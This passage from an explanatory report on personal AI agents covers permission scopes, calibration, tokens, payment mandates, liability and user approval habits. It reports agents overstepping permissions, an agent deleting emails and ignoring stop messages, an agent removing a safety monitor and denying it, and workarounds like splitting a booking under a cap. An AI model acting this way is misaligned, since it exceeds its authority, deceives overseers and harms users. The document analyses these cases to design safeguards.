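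A designer might try to prevent this by penalising the agent for acting without permission. A penalty of 3 points would bring the threshold back to 0.95, but the threshold would fall to 0.88 again if questions became another 3 points more annoying. A large enough benefit, or enough irritation, will outweigh any fixed penalty.

Tang and colleagues instead remove forbidden actions before the agent compares anything. An action has to pass two tests:

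1. The user's recorded permission covers it. Silence always passes this test, and a question that asks for permission can also pass.
2. The probability of a severe loss is below a fixed limit. Suppose Ruth will accept at most a 2% chance of losing more than 30 points. The agent may then buy the non-refundable ticket only if *p* is at least 0.98, even though the expected values favour buying it from 0.95.

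If the agent has no permission to book, it can only stay silent or ask. If its questions annoy Ruth more, the threshold for asking rises from 0.11 to 0.44, and the agent still cannot book. It therefore interrupts her less, which is presumably what she wanted.

This rule will sometimes make the agent pass up something good. Suppose a pipe bursts while Ruth is on a plane, and her agent has no permission to hire a plumber. The agent should not hire one, even though the expected benefit is very large. The agent itself estimates the benefit, so an exception for large benefits would also let a mistaken or manipulated agent act, which the rule exists to prevent. Ruth would do better to grant a capped permission for emergencies in advance. Without one, the agent can still message her and, if she allows it, her neighbour.

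Ruth's approval of her last six train tickets gives the agent some reason to raise *p* for the seventh, but not permission to buy it without asking. Each time, she agreed to one journey at one price, and she may have said yes to some because declining was a nuisance. In Tang and colleagues' model, ordinary feedback changes the agent's beliefs about the user, but only a verified event, such as consent or withdrawal, changes its permission.

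Some systems predict whether a user would approve an action. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) objects that a probabilistic prediction cannot guarantee that a safety limit will hold. It also criticises the "Always Allow" button, because a user who presses it to send one financial report may authorise every future email, to anyone and with any attachment.

There is good evidence that agents do not reliably stay within their permissions on their own. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models on 286 tasks built from 44 real cases in which agents had overstepped. In each task, the forbidden action was technically possible, but the agent could finish without it. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In one task, the user asked for a quarterly target that was in the agent's workspace, but the agent searched the home directory and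 read a private finance file.

In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped about as often when the forbidden action caused direct harm (17.9%) as when it did not (20.8%). A safety test that counts only harm would miss the second group. Agents overstepped more under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%), and extra reasoning made no overall difference. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, against 21.6% for the rest. This correlation remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model and the type of task, but it does not establish that asking prevented overstepping.

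A second model that checks each action is not a dependable substitute for a clear limit. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automatic checkers in three widely used programming agents. When the checkers had only the user's original request as a guide, they approved between 54% and 93% of actions outside its scope. This was partly because the request often lacked the information needed to judge the action, as with Ruth's instruction to keep her life in order.

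### What breaks the calculation

Even within its permission, an agent that follows the formula can still choose badly if its probabilities are poorly calibrated. A well-calibrated agent is right about nine times in ten when it gives a probability of 0.9. Suppose the agent is 97% sure that Ruth wants the non-refundable ticket, but in cases like this she wants it only 85% of the time. It will book the ticket, even though booking has a true expected value of 2.5 and asking has one of about 6.7.

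Checking calibration requires a record of the agent's estimates and what the user actually wanted. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Overall accuracy is much less informative, because if Ruth needs help at one moment in a hundred, an agent that never speaks is right 99% of the time. Tang and colleagues recommend also reporting unnecessary interventions per hour, which is closer to what a user would notice.

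The values are harder to obtain than the probabilities. The −40 stood for the loss of a non-refundable fare, but that loss might be a minor annoyance in one month and leave too little for groceries in another. Ruth is unlikely to fill in a table of utilities. She could more easily answer Horvitz's question of how sure the agent should be before it asks or acts, and give different answers for calendar entries and purchases. If the agent cannot estimate the stakes, it should assume the higher figure.

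The agent gets feedback when Ruth accepts or rejects a suggestion, but when it stays silent, it usually gets none on whether she would have wanted help. If the provider trains it to increase acceptance, it will learn to make suggestions when she tends to say yes, which may not be when she needs them. Tang and colleagues warn that persuasive default settings can also produce a high acceptance rate.

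One remedy is to randomly make or withhold low-risk suggestions and compare the results. For example, the agent could mention some price drops, stay silent about others, and later ask Ruth whether she would have liked to know. Tang and colleagues would allow such experiments only with ethical approval and safeguards, and nobody should randomly withhold warnings about unpaid insurance. Old logs cannot fully replace these experiments, because if an agent always stayed silent in some situation, its records don't show what speaking would have achieved.

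### How well current agents judge the moment

Benchmarks for agents that take initiative used to rely heavily on constructed conversations with a single correct moment to speak. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) instead keeps the contribution to a group chat fixed and judges its timing by the participants' preferences. Personal agents need broader tests, because the right moment also depends on what the agent is about to do.

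*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models access to the simulated email, calendars, chats, contacts and wallets of 50 fictional people. Each of the 400 scenarios is a series of events, and at a given point the agent can look things up and then stay silent, alert the user, prepare something or act. Twenty trained annotators judged 8,000 responses, with one annotator per response.

The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave an acceptable response 72.88% of the time, and the best open model did so 56.63% of the time. Among the rejected responses, 61.20% came too early or went too far. Premature responses were almost three times as common as late ones. The scenarios are artificial and the annotators had similar backgrounds, so these figures do not show how often an agent would annoy Ruth, but they do suggest that most of its mistakes would be acting too early or going too far.

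Staying silent more often does not always help. At 623 points where Pei and colleagues could compare two Gemini models, the one that intervened 29 percentage points more often had an acceptance rate 15 points lower. But in a similar comparison of two Qwen models, the one that intervened more often had a rate 14 points higher. Reading the available records looked more promising. Annotators accepted 59.0% of alerts from agents that had read relevant files or database entries, compared with 40.8% from agents that had not. Where Ruth has already granted access, looking in her files takes none of her attention, so an agent should usually do it before asking her anything.

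An agent can read a permission and still exceed it. In one scenario, the user's records allowed the agent to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen 3.8 27B sent exactly that. Claude Opus 5.5 read the same restriction but added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning, and the annotator rejected its message as excessive.

HALO resets the situation for every response, so it cannot measure how one intervention affects the next. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) introduces Proactivity-Gym to measure this. It has ten scenarios that last seven to ten simulated days, each with three versions of the user who differ in how independently they want the agent to act. The researchers tested 23 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and memory.

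Claude Opus 5 did best at finding and completing useful work, with an average score of 65.1 out of 100. It correctly put urgent work first and deferred the rest in 51.7% of cases, while every other model scored below 20%. This measure covers how the agent schedules work under limited resources and deadlines, as well as interruptions. Opus 5 chose the degree of independence the user wanted only 52.4% of the time. These results are for models with extended reasoning switched off. When Oh and colleagues increased extended reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol, the quality of its work improved, but its match with users' wishes levelled off.

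They also asked 30 people to read logs of agents' actions. In one log, a user who is learning a language tells the agent to get her confirmation before adding any review session to her calendar. On day 2 it asks first. On day 4 it adds a suitable session that clashes with nothing, but tells her only afterwards. Across logs of this kind, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale after the agent overstepped, and rose by only 1.27 when it behaved properly again. The participants were reading about somebody else's calendar, but the result fits the case for treating permission separately from benefit, because a good outcome did not make up for failing to ask.

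Timing also affected whether people accepted the agent's work. Participants accepted only 26.7% of correct but unrequested work that competed with what the user was doing. They accepted 97.8% when the agent did the work while the user was away, even if it needed correcting the next morning. Ruth's agent could likewise compare insurance policies overnight and show her the results at breakfast.

To follow such preferences, an agent has to remember them. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents learn how a person wants to be consulted. They simulated four users over 99 sessions covering four months, basing them on television characters but changing their names and workplaces. Each user had 14 preferences, such as when the agent should act alone and when it should contact them, with separate settings for work and personal life. Five of each user's settings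 changed during the simulation. The users never stated their settings directly, so the agents had to infer them from the users' reactions.

Without any memory, the agents chose the right setting 49.6% of the time, barely better than the 45.2% expected from guessing. Three memory systems that search past conversations for relevant passages did no better. They tended to retrieve what the user had done, and left out her objections to the agent's behaviour. A fourth system, which keeps a running summary and shows all of it to the agent, reached 59.2%.

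The summary also helped agents keep up with changes a little. They chose correctly both before and after a change in 25.4% of cases, compared with 11.2% without memory. But agents with the summary did worse when a user's preferences differed between work and personal life, getting both right only 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% without memory. If Ruth lets her agent reschedule work meetings freely but wants to see every message to her family before it is sent, the agent could easily start messaging her family without showing her first.

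The agent did far better when Li and colleagues showed it the correct setting at the moment of decision, choosing correctly almost every time. Ruth should therefore be able to write down how she wants to be consulted, and the agent should see that setting whenever it applies. But even when agents chose correctly, they behaved suitably only 60% of the time for the five hardest settings. Two of those settings concerned how to ask for missing information, and there the agents mostly asked too little and filled the gaps with assumptions. Software can enforce some settings whatever the model does, for example by holding a message until Ruth approves it.

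## Writing the permission and enforcing it

Software can hold a message for Ruth's approval only if somebody has written down which messages to hold. Her instruction to keep her life in order doesn't specify them, and connecting an account determines what the agent can reach but not what it may spend or why. She needs a permission, which is a record of what the agent may do, on what, for what purpose, up to what amount and until when.

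### What a permission contains

In September 2025 OpenAI added a rule on limits for agents to its Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) compare the agent to a consultant working for a client under an agreed scope of work. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks the agent and the user to agree on which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as money spent or data used) and when it must stop for approval. OpenAI suggests storing the agreement as a record with fields for the allowed tools, constraints on those tools, a cut-off time, a maximum cost, and free text for anything else.

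That record suits a single task, such as a trip. A personal agent works for months and deals with companies its user may never have heard of, so its permission should also name the people and businesses it may deal with, and say how the user can withdraw the permission and what the agent should do in doubtful cases. Ruth's might read as follows.

| Part | Ruth's wording | What can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
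| Purpose | Household bills, appointments, deliveries and school messages. Nothing to do with my job or my health records. | Mostly the model's judgement |
| Allowed actions | Read my email and calendar. Draft replies. Add entries to my own calendar. Pay bills and buy household goods within the limits below. | Access settings in each account |
| Accounts and counterparties | My email, calendar and shopping accounts, and one virtual card. Pay only the gas, water and internet companies, using the payment details already on file. Buy only from shops I have used before. | A list of approved payees and shops in the payment software |
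| Spending cap | $120 a bill and $300 a month for bills. $50 an order and $100 a month for household goods. Taxes, delivery and fees count. | A limit on the card |
| Always confirm | Sending a message. Moving an appointment. A new payee or changed payment details. A price more than half as high again as last time. Anything non-refundable. Starting, changing or ending a subscription or membership. | A hold that only Ruth can release |
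| Never | Delete email. Change a password. Give anyone else access. Cancel insurance. | Withholding the access |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or sooner if I have not opened the app for 14 days. | An end date on every credential |
| Revocation | When I press stop, drop everything in progress, give up all access and tell me what is unfinished. | The provider's software and each connected service |
| When unsure | Take a step you can undo, or wait, and ask me. If I do not answer, the answer is no. | The model's judgement |

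Ruth also sets a monthly total, because with only a cap on each order, an agent could still place twenty orders of $49 in an afternoon. The line about changed payment details guards against a common fraud, where someone poses as a supplier and emails a new account number. OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It includes the same case, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026): an agent that pays bills automatically should ask first if the bank details have changed.

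Ruth's end date follows the 2025 version, in which OpenAI requires every scope to include a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope. Ruth will probably have forgotten by spring what she allowed in December.

Revoking a permission is different from switching the agent off. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, separates the user's power to end an agent's authority from the operator's power to shut the agent down. Different parties can hold these powers. For example, Ruth can withdraw Muse's authority to act for her, but Meta runs the machine. Her withdrawal has to apply to any work already under way. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, relays a TechCrunch report that a tester of Instinct, another personal assistant, received a summary of her inbox hours after she had disconnected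 her account.

### Testing the wording on a hotel

Suppose Ruth now writes, "Book a good hotel near my sister's for next weekend." Her existing permission doesn't cover travel or orders above $50, so the agent has to work out how much new permission she is giving. "Book" is fairly clear, but "good" could mean quiet, cheap, close or luxurious.

The law of agency, which governs people who act on another's behalf, has long dealt with such gaps. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) explain that an agent's actual authority includes implied authority to do whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. In their example, an agent has to send a document overnight, for at most $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. A courier charges $95 and the postal service $75. If the post has been unreliable lately, the agent probably has the authority to choose the courier. By the same reasoning,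 Ruth's agent may choose between two decent hotels. But she gave no price, and nothing in her message implies one.

A user can test such wording by looking for the most expensive booking that a stranger could defend under it. A non-refundable suite at $640 a night would count as "a good hotel". If that would upset Ruth, the request needs a price limit. Verbs need the same test. Vogel cites a Forbes report about the investor Jason Yeh, who asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, leaving him with a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved. An agent should treat "find", "hold" and "book" as different actions.

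The agent can usually settle all this with one question. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 document, a user asks for a business trip to London. The assistant proposes flights on the given dates, three nights near Canary Wharf and a total budget of $4,000, with every booking made within 24 hours, and asks whether the plan is right. Ruth's agent could write, "One room, Friday to Sunday, within two miles of your sister's, at most $280 including taxes, free cancellation until Thursday. Shall I book the best-reviewed one?" If she says yes, she has given permission for one booking. If every suitable room costs $285, the agent has to ask again.

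A spending cap won't catch every bad purchase. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. Ruth's $50 cap would have allowed that order, but the line about unusual prices would have stopped it. That line will also produce some needless questions, for example when bird flu makes all eggs expensive.

### Instruction, training or software

Someone also has to decide where to put each limit. The simplest place is the prompt, the text that the model reads before it acts. An instruction there is easy to write or change, and it can express distinctions that are hard to program, such as that between household matters and Ruth's job. It works only while it is in the model's input and the model interprets it correctly and gives it priority over everything else it reads, including a malicious email.

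A developer can instead train a model to be cautious, such as by pausing before it deletes anything. The user then doesn't have to remember to ask for caution, and the model can also apply it in situations that nobody listed. But training doesn't guarantee caution, and Ruth can't adjust or check it. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, trained models still overstepped in about a fifth of runs.

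Software outside the model can refuse an action whatever the model outputs. For example, a card with a $50 limit declines every $60 payment. But such restrictions are crude, because the limit applies equally to a kettle and a birthday present, or to a good hotel and a bad one.

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). The agent had only an instruction to restrain it. In her own account, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), Yue asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens a conversation by summarising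 it. The summary left out her instruction, and the agent started deleting. Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. she sent three messages telling it to stop. It carried on, and she ran to the computer to stop it by hand.

The limit was an instruction in the prompt, and it failed just when the task became large enough to do real damage, so a trial on a small inbox could not have revealed the problem. The explanation is Yue's own diagnosis, and it accounts for the first deletions better than the later ones, because she sent the messages telling the agent to stop after it had begun. The model's training did not prevent the deletions either. OpenAI's 2025 document includes a very similar request, to clean up an inbox by deleting old promotional emails. It recommends offering to archive them instead, and showing the user a list before unsubscribing from anything. The model in Yue's agent took no such precautions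 once it had lost her instruction.

Read-only access doesn't work for users who want an agent to tidy as well as advise. Instead, a developer can store standing instructions outside the conversation and reinsert them after every compaction. The software can also limit how many messages the agent moves in an hour. Most importantly, "stop" should cut off the agent's access directly. Yue's messages went to the model, so they worked only if the model followed them.

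A restriction of this kind works only if the model cannot change or bypass it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI had just disclosed a case in which one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Similarly, an agent with full control of Ruth's computer could edit a settings file stored there. It could also use another route to an account if only one is blocked. For example, if its email tool cannot send messages but its browser is signed in to her webmail, it can still send them. Ruth should therefore use software to enforce every limit that software can check, such as limits on amounts, payees, dates and kinds of action, and use the prompt only for limits that depend on meaning.

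### Passwords, tokens and mandates

The best place to check many of these limits is the service that holds the account. A password is a poor way to let an agent in, because it opens everything Ruth can open and works until she changes it. The usual alternative is OAuth, a standard that, as Genasci Smith and colleagues explain, lets outside applications have limited access to an account without exposing the password. In outline:

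1. The agent sends Ruth to her email service with a request for particular access, such as reading messages.
2. She signs in there, looks at the request and agrees to it. The agent never sees her password.
3. The service gives the agent a token, a string of characters that represents this access and nothing more.
4. The agent attaches the token to each request. If it tries to send a message with a token for reading, the service refuses.
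5. The token expires, often within an hour or so, and the agent has to get another. If Ruth has withdrawn her consent by then, the service won't issue one.

A narrow scope limits the damage from an attack as well as from a mistake. Vogel describes a flaw in Muse's Mac app that could have let malware already on a computer hijack the assistant. The security researcher Patrick Wardle exposed the flaw in September 2026, and Meta quickly fixed it. Malware that takes over Ruth's agent can do whatever the agent's tokens allow, so a token that only lets the agent read her calendar is much less useful to a thief than her password. A copied token also works only for a short time.

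Tokens can't enforce every limit a user might want, because each service decides which scopes to offer. An email service may offer permission to send email but not permission to send it only to the school. The agent's provider then has to check the recipient in its own software before it uses the token. Some connections have no authorisation at all. The Model Context Protocol, one of the main standards for connecting agents to tools, makes it optional, and Genasci Smith and colleagues report that developers have implemented it unevenly.

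On many websites an agent signs in as its user, as dots now can with a password manager. The shop cannot distinguish the agent from Ruth, so it does not know that this visitor may spend only $50, and it cannot shut out the agent without shutting out Ruth too. Riedl and Desai point out that the outsider's position matters in agency law. Someone who deals with an agent needs to know that it acts for another person, the principal, to decide whether to do business with that person and whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong.

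Banks faced the same difficulty in October 2026. According to Vogel, major financial institutions reported personal agents operating inside customers' online accounts, and one agent called a bank without authorisation to file a complaint. Schwab's chief executive said the firm was blocking unauthorised agents. David Sacks, a White House adviser, replied that customers had shared their data willingly and that these were not cyberattacks. Sacks may well be right about most customers, but a bank that receives only a correct password cannot tell whether Ruth or a thief sent the agent.

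*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy. It would extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, so that an agent carries three credentials. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third records the specific powers the user has delegated to that agent. Ruth's bank could then confirm that she had allowed this agent only to read her statements, and refuse a transfer. The paper also proposes translating permissions written in ordinary language into rules that software can enforce and people can inspect.

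The scheme helps only where banks and shops adopt it. It also creates a risk that a shared password does not. A shop that can read Ruth's $50 limit learns that it can charge her $49. A better credential would prove that a purchase is within her limit without revealing the limit.

In a dispute over a payment, it also matters exactly what the user agreed to buy. Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 to record this in *mandates*, digitally signed statements that nobody can alter without detection. In the original design, if Ruth is present, she signs a cart mandate that lists the kettle and its price. If she doesn't want the agent to ask her before buying, she signs an intent mandate in advance that sets conditions, such as buying a kettle before Friday for at most $45. The agent may then complete a purchase that meets them. A payment mandate shows the card network and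 the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

A signed cart is good evidence that Ruth approved this kettle at this price, but it is no evidence that the agent offered her a fair choice of kettles. Signing an intent mandate also does not clarify vague wording such as "a good hotel". Ruth's approval does not guarantee that she will get the kettle, either. OpenAI (2026) warns users that approving a dot's purchase does not by itself confirm the order, and tells them to check the merchant's confirmation.

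### What developers tell their models about scope

Tokens and mandates still leave much to the model's judgement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have published rules on how their models should use that judgement.

Under OpenAI's 2025 document, an agent must stay within the scope the user agreed to, even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. If a wider scope would help, the agent should ask for one. Any other agent it delegates work to must keep to the same limits and obey the same order to stop.

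OpenAI reorganised the October 2026 version around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which Constantin explains as grasping what people actually want instead of following instructions word for word. That could conflict with staying in scope. An agent convinced that Ruth really wants to leave her gym might cancel the membership for her. OpenAI tries to prevent this in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The model may help a user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Mowshowitz also notes a new rule against getting round restrictions through delegation or indirect action. According to KIberblick, preferences that the model infers from past conversations may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank.

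OpenAI now lets users explicitly override the model's duty to control side effects, which no user could do before. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but passes on an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. A more serious complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases.

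Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement. Under it, Claude should stay within the scope of what it has been asked and authorised to do, which is one of several standards Anthropic borrows from conscientious professional work. Anthropic also asks Claude to take special care before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. Waiting for a person can take a long time, so Claude should look for ways to keep working in the meantime.

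Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires Microsoft's models to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's article *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

Suppose Ruth needs a hotel for two nights and has approved a booking of up to $280, but the only room left costs $155 a night. The agent could make two one-night bookings, each under the limit. OpenAI's rule against indirect action and Microsoft's rule against workarounds both forbid this, and a conscientious professional would not try it. Under all three standards, the agent should tell Ruth that the room costs $310 and let her decide. The documents differ more where there is no written rule, because Anthropic leaves more to Claude's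 judgement and Microsoft accepts more unfinished tasks. None of the documents guarantees that a model will behave as described, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Payment software that adds the two bookings together would block the workaround regardless of what the model had learned.

### Who bears the loss

Suppose Ruth's agent, sent to buy a $40 kettle, orders a $400 espresso machine. If the agent were a person, it would be fairly clear who should pay. In Riedl and Desai's example, an agent with authority to spend $100 on overnight delivery spends $150, and has to pay the $50 difference if the extra spending is beyond its authority. The prospect of paying also gives human agents a reason to be careful. Software has no money and no penalty can deter it, so Ruth, the shop, the bank or the provider has to pay the extra $360.

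The shop is in a strong position. Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, the law protects an outsider who reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that an agent has authority. If the agent signed in as Ruth, the shop could reasonably believe the order was hers. American state laws based on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act also recognise contracts that automated programs make without human review. Ruth can return the machine if the shop accepts returns, but she may have no other claim against the shop. Her claim would be stronger if the agent had presented a credential stating her limit and the shop had ignored it, because the order would no longer have looked authorised.

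Her bank may not help either. Regulation Z, the federal rule on credit cards, caps a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use at $50. But a use is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic transfers, generally doesn't protect a customer from someone she gave her card or login to until she tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. Regulators wrote both rules with people in mind, and it is unclear how they apply to a program that had a valid card number but broke its user's spending limit.

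That leaves the provider. Vogel reports that California now prevents companies from avoiding civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. This removes a defence, but Ruth would still have to show that the provider was at fault or broke a promise to her. Vogel also mentions a proposal by Senators Hawley and Murphy to extend federal anti-hacking law to companies that build or run agents, if those agents recklessly cause damage. Buying an unwanted espresso machine probably would not count as reckless damage. Congress has passed no general law on agents, and the AI AGENT Act was still a discussion draft in August 2026.

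Courts have yet to settle who is responsible for what an agent does. They could treat the agent as a tool, which would make its order Ruth's own, as if she had clicked the wrong button. Or they could treat it more like a human agent with limited authority, and then her written permission would matter a great deal. They would also have to divide responsibility between developer and deployer, and someone who runs OpenClaw on her own computer may count as the deployer.

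Vogel argues that companies should decide before launch who investigates an assistant's unauthorised actions, who can halt them and how to compensate users. Ruth's permission could include a matching promise from the provider to refund any loss from an action outside its terms. That would cover the espresso machine, which is well over her cap, but might not cover a bad hotel that met every condition she had agreed to. She would also need to find out about the unauthorised action quickly. Vogel cites a public record of 59 agent incidents, compiled by the security firm Manifold, in which the median incident took 70 days to come to light. By then many shops would no longer take the machine back.

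## Giving users grounds for trust: approvals, records and explanations

Ruth would want to know about the espresso machine while she can still return it. If she had to approve every order, she would catch it, provided she reads what she approves. She could also catch it in a record of past orders, if she looks in time and the entry is accurate. How much she needs to check depends on how far she can reasonably trust the agent and the company behind it.

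### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Reliance is a behaviour. Ruth relies on her agent when she stops opening the gas bill because the agent will pay it. Trust is an attitude towards the agent, and trustworthiness is a property of the agent and its provider. Ruth may have no time to do the job herself and so rely on an agent she distrusts, or she may trust one that doesn't deserve it.

In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) draw on philosophy to distinguish reliance, trust and justified trust. On their account, relying on something means predicting what it will do from what it has done. Trusting it also means expecting good motives or a commitment, so a person who trusts can feel betrayed. Trust is justified if the person's evidence gives them good reason to believe that it is deserved.

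That evidence has to cover the competence and alignment of both the assistant and its developer. If the agent has bought forty household items without a wrong size or late delivery, Ruth has good evidence of its competence but hardly any of its alignment, because the kettle that cost $12 too much would look normal in that history. Manzini and colleagues would look for evidence in the assistant's design, the company's practices and governance by third parties. For Ruth, these might be a spending limit she can test, a company rule against ranking products by commission, and an outside auditor who checks that the company follows that rule.

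Some philosophers object that the concept of trust doesn't apply to software, because software has no motives. Manzini and colleagues reply that people can trust software indirectly, by trusting those who make and test it. They add that AI systems are too unpredictable for people to merely rely on them, and that trust typically involves uncertainty. The second reply is weaker, because the weather is also unpredictable and nobody trusts it in this sense.

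Bryson, in *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, rejects trust as the goal. She defines it as a relationship between peers, in which one leaves the other free to act and even to defect. Neither a company with millions of users nor its software is a user's peer. Bryson wants societies to hold powerful organisations accountable, which requires the ability to trace who is responsible for what. Transparency is useful as a means to that. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, also think talk of trust is misplaced.

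The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both would want evidence from the provider. Manzini and colleagues write that people who cannot judge another party's motives should depend on assurances and guarantees, particularly where interests may conflict. They want the evidence to help Ruth decide, whereas Bryson thinks it has to reach someone who can impose consequences, such as a regulator or a court. Ruth cannot impose consequences on Meta, so she needs the evidence to reach someone who can. But a regulator usually acts after the harm, and she has to decide tonight whether the agent may pay the bill, so she also needs evidence she can use herself.

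### What happens to people who are asked too often

One form of trust makes approvals less useful. *Caveat usor* (2023) describes trust as an unquestioning attitude, in which a person stops asking whether something is doing its job. If Ruth trusts her agent this way, she may approve its requests without reading them. The best data on whether people do this come from programmers, whose coding agents ask permission before running commands or changing files.

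Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners check each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It advises governments against requiring people to approve every action.

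Anthropic acknowledges that other explanations also fit. The product asks for approval by default, so some users may have wanted a different setting from the start and only later found it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. This style of supervision suits programmers, who often watch the agent and can test its work. But Ruth's agent works while her phone is in her bag, and she cannot test whether a message to her sister was tactful.

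*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Claude Code stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns, far less often than Anthropic had reported. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote. These developers are early adopters, which may explain part of the difference from Anthropic's findings. The study also found that agents rarely signalled uncertainty, and that errors typically came to light only when users inspected the work.

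People seem to inspect less as they gain experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Their approval rate for changes written by people fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, because reviewers whose approval rate rose more also tended to cut back more on comments. But they did not measure the code's quality, and better code could also lead reviewers to approve more and comment less.

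An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) avoids that ambiguity. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker, which uses a model to review each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so adding their approval to the checker would have made very little difference.

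Anthropic published these figures to justify making the checker the default, and the testers were working on someone else's project with nothing at stake. Ruth would probably read requests to spend her own money more carefully at first, but perhaps not by the fiftieth request. Plainly dangerous commands are also easier to recognise than actions that go beyond the user's request, which the permission checkers described earlier often let through. The results now also matter outside programming, because in October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

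Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the requested commands were probably safe, and a plan leaves more room for differences of taste. Still, people evidently read some of what an agent shows them.

### Asking only when something is at risk

One remedy is to ask less often and at better moments. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, tested it with 450 people in the United States. Participants first supplied real personal information, including things they did not want the others in a conversation to know. An agent then spoke for them in a simulated group chat, either a work meeting or a discussion of a family trip. The experiment had three levels of autonomy:

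- *No autonomy.* The participant approved or edited every message before the agent sent it.
- *Risk-contingent autonomy.* The agent sent messages by itself, but held one for approval if a detector found potentially sensitive information in it.
- *Full autonomy.* The participant could only watch.

Zhang and colleagues combined each of these with three levels of personalisation. The agent had all of the participant's information, only what they had not marked as private, or none. This made nine groups of about 50 people each.

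At every level of autonomy, people were most concerned about privacy and trusted the agent least when it had all the information, but the differences were smaller with risk-contingent autonomy. People whose agents had risk-contingent autonomy reported less concern and more trust than people who approved every message. They also felt more in control, although they had less control. Concern and trust did not differ significantly between full autonomy and no autonomy.

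When the agent had all the information, 68% of participants with risk-contingent autonomy recognised that it had used something private, compared with 62% of those who approved everything and 58% of those who watched. Each group had about 50 people, so the gap between 68% and 62% is about three participants, which is weak evidence that selective questions make people more alert. More worryingly, over a third of the people who saw every message before it went out did not spot the leak.

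The detector gave three false alarms in 2,250 messages, but it missed 61 disclosures, about one in six. Participants therefore put more trust in an agent that let some private information through without asking them than in one that showed them everything. Their trust rose with their feeling of control, which a provider could increase without making the agent safer. The study took 12 to 15 minutes and the chat partners were software, so it cannot show whether people would still read the requests after a month.

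### Previews, delays and digests

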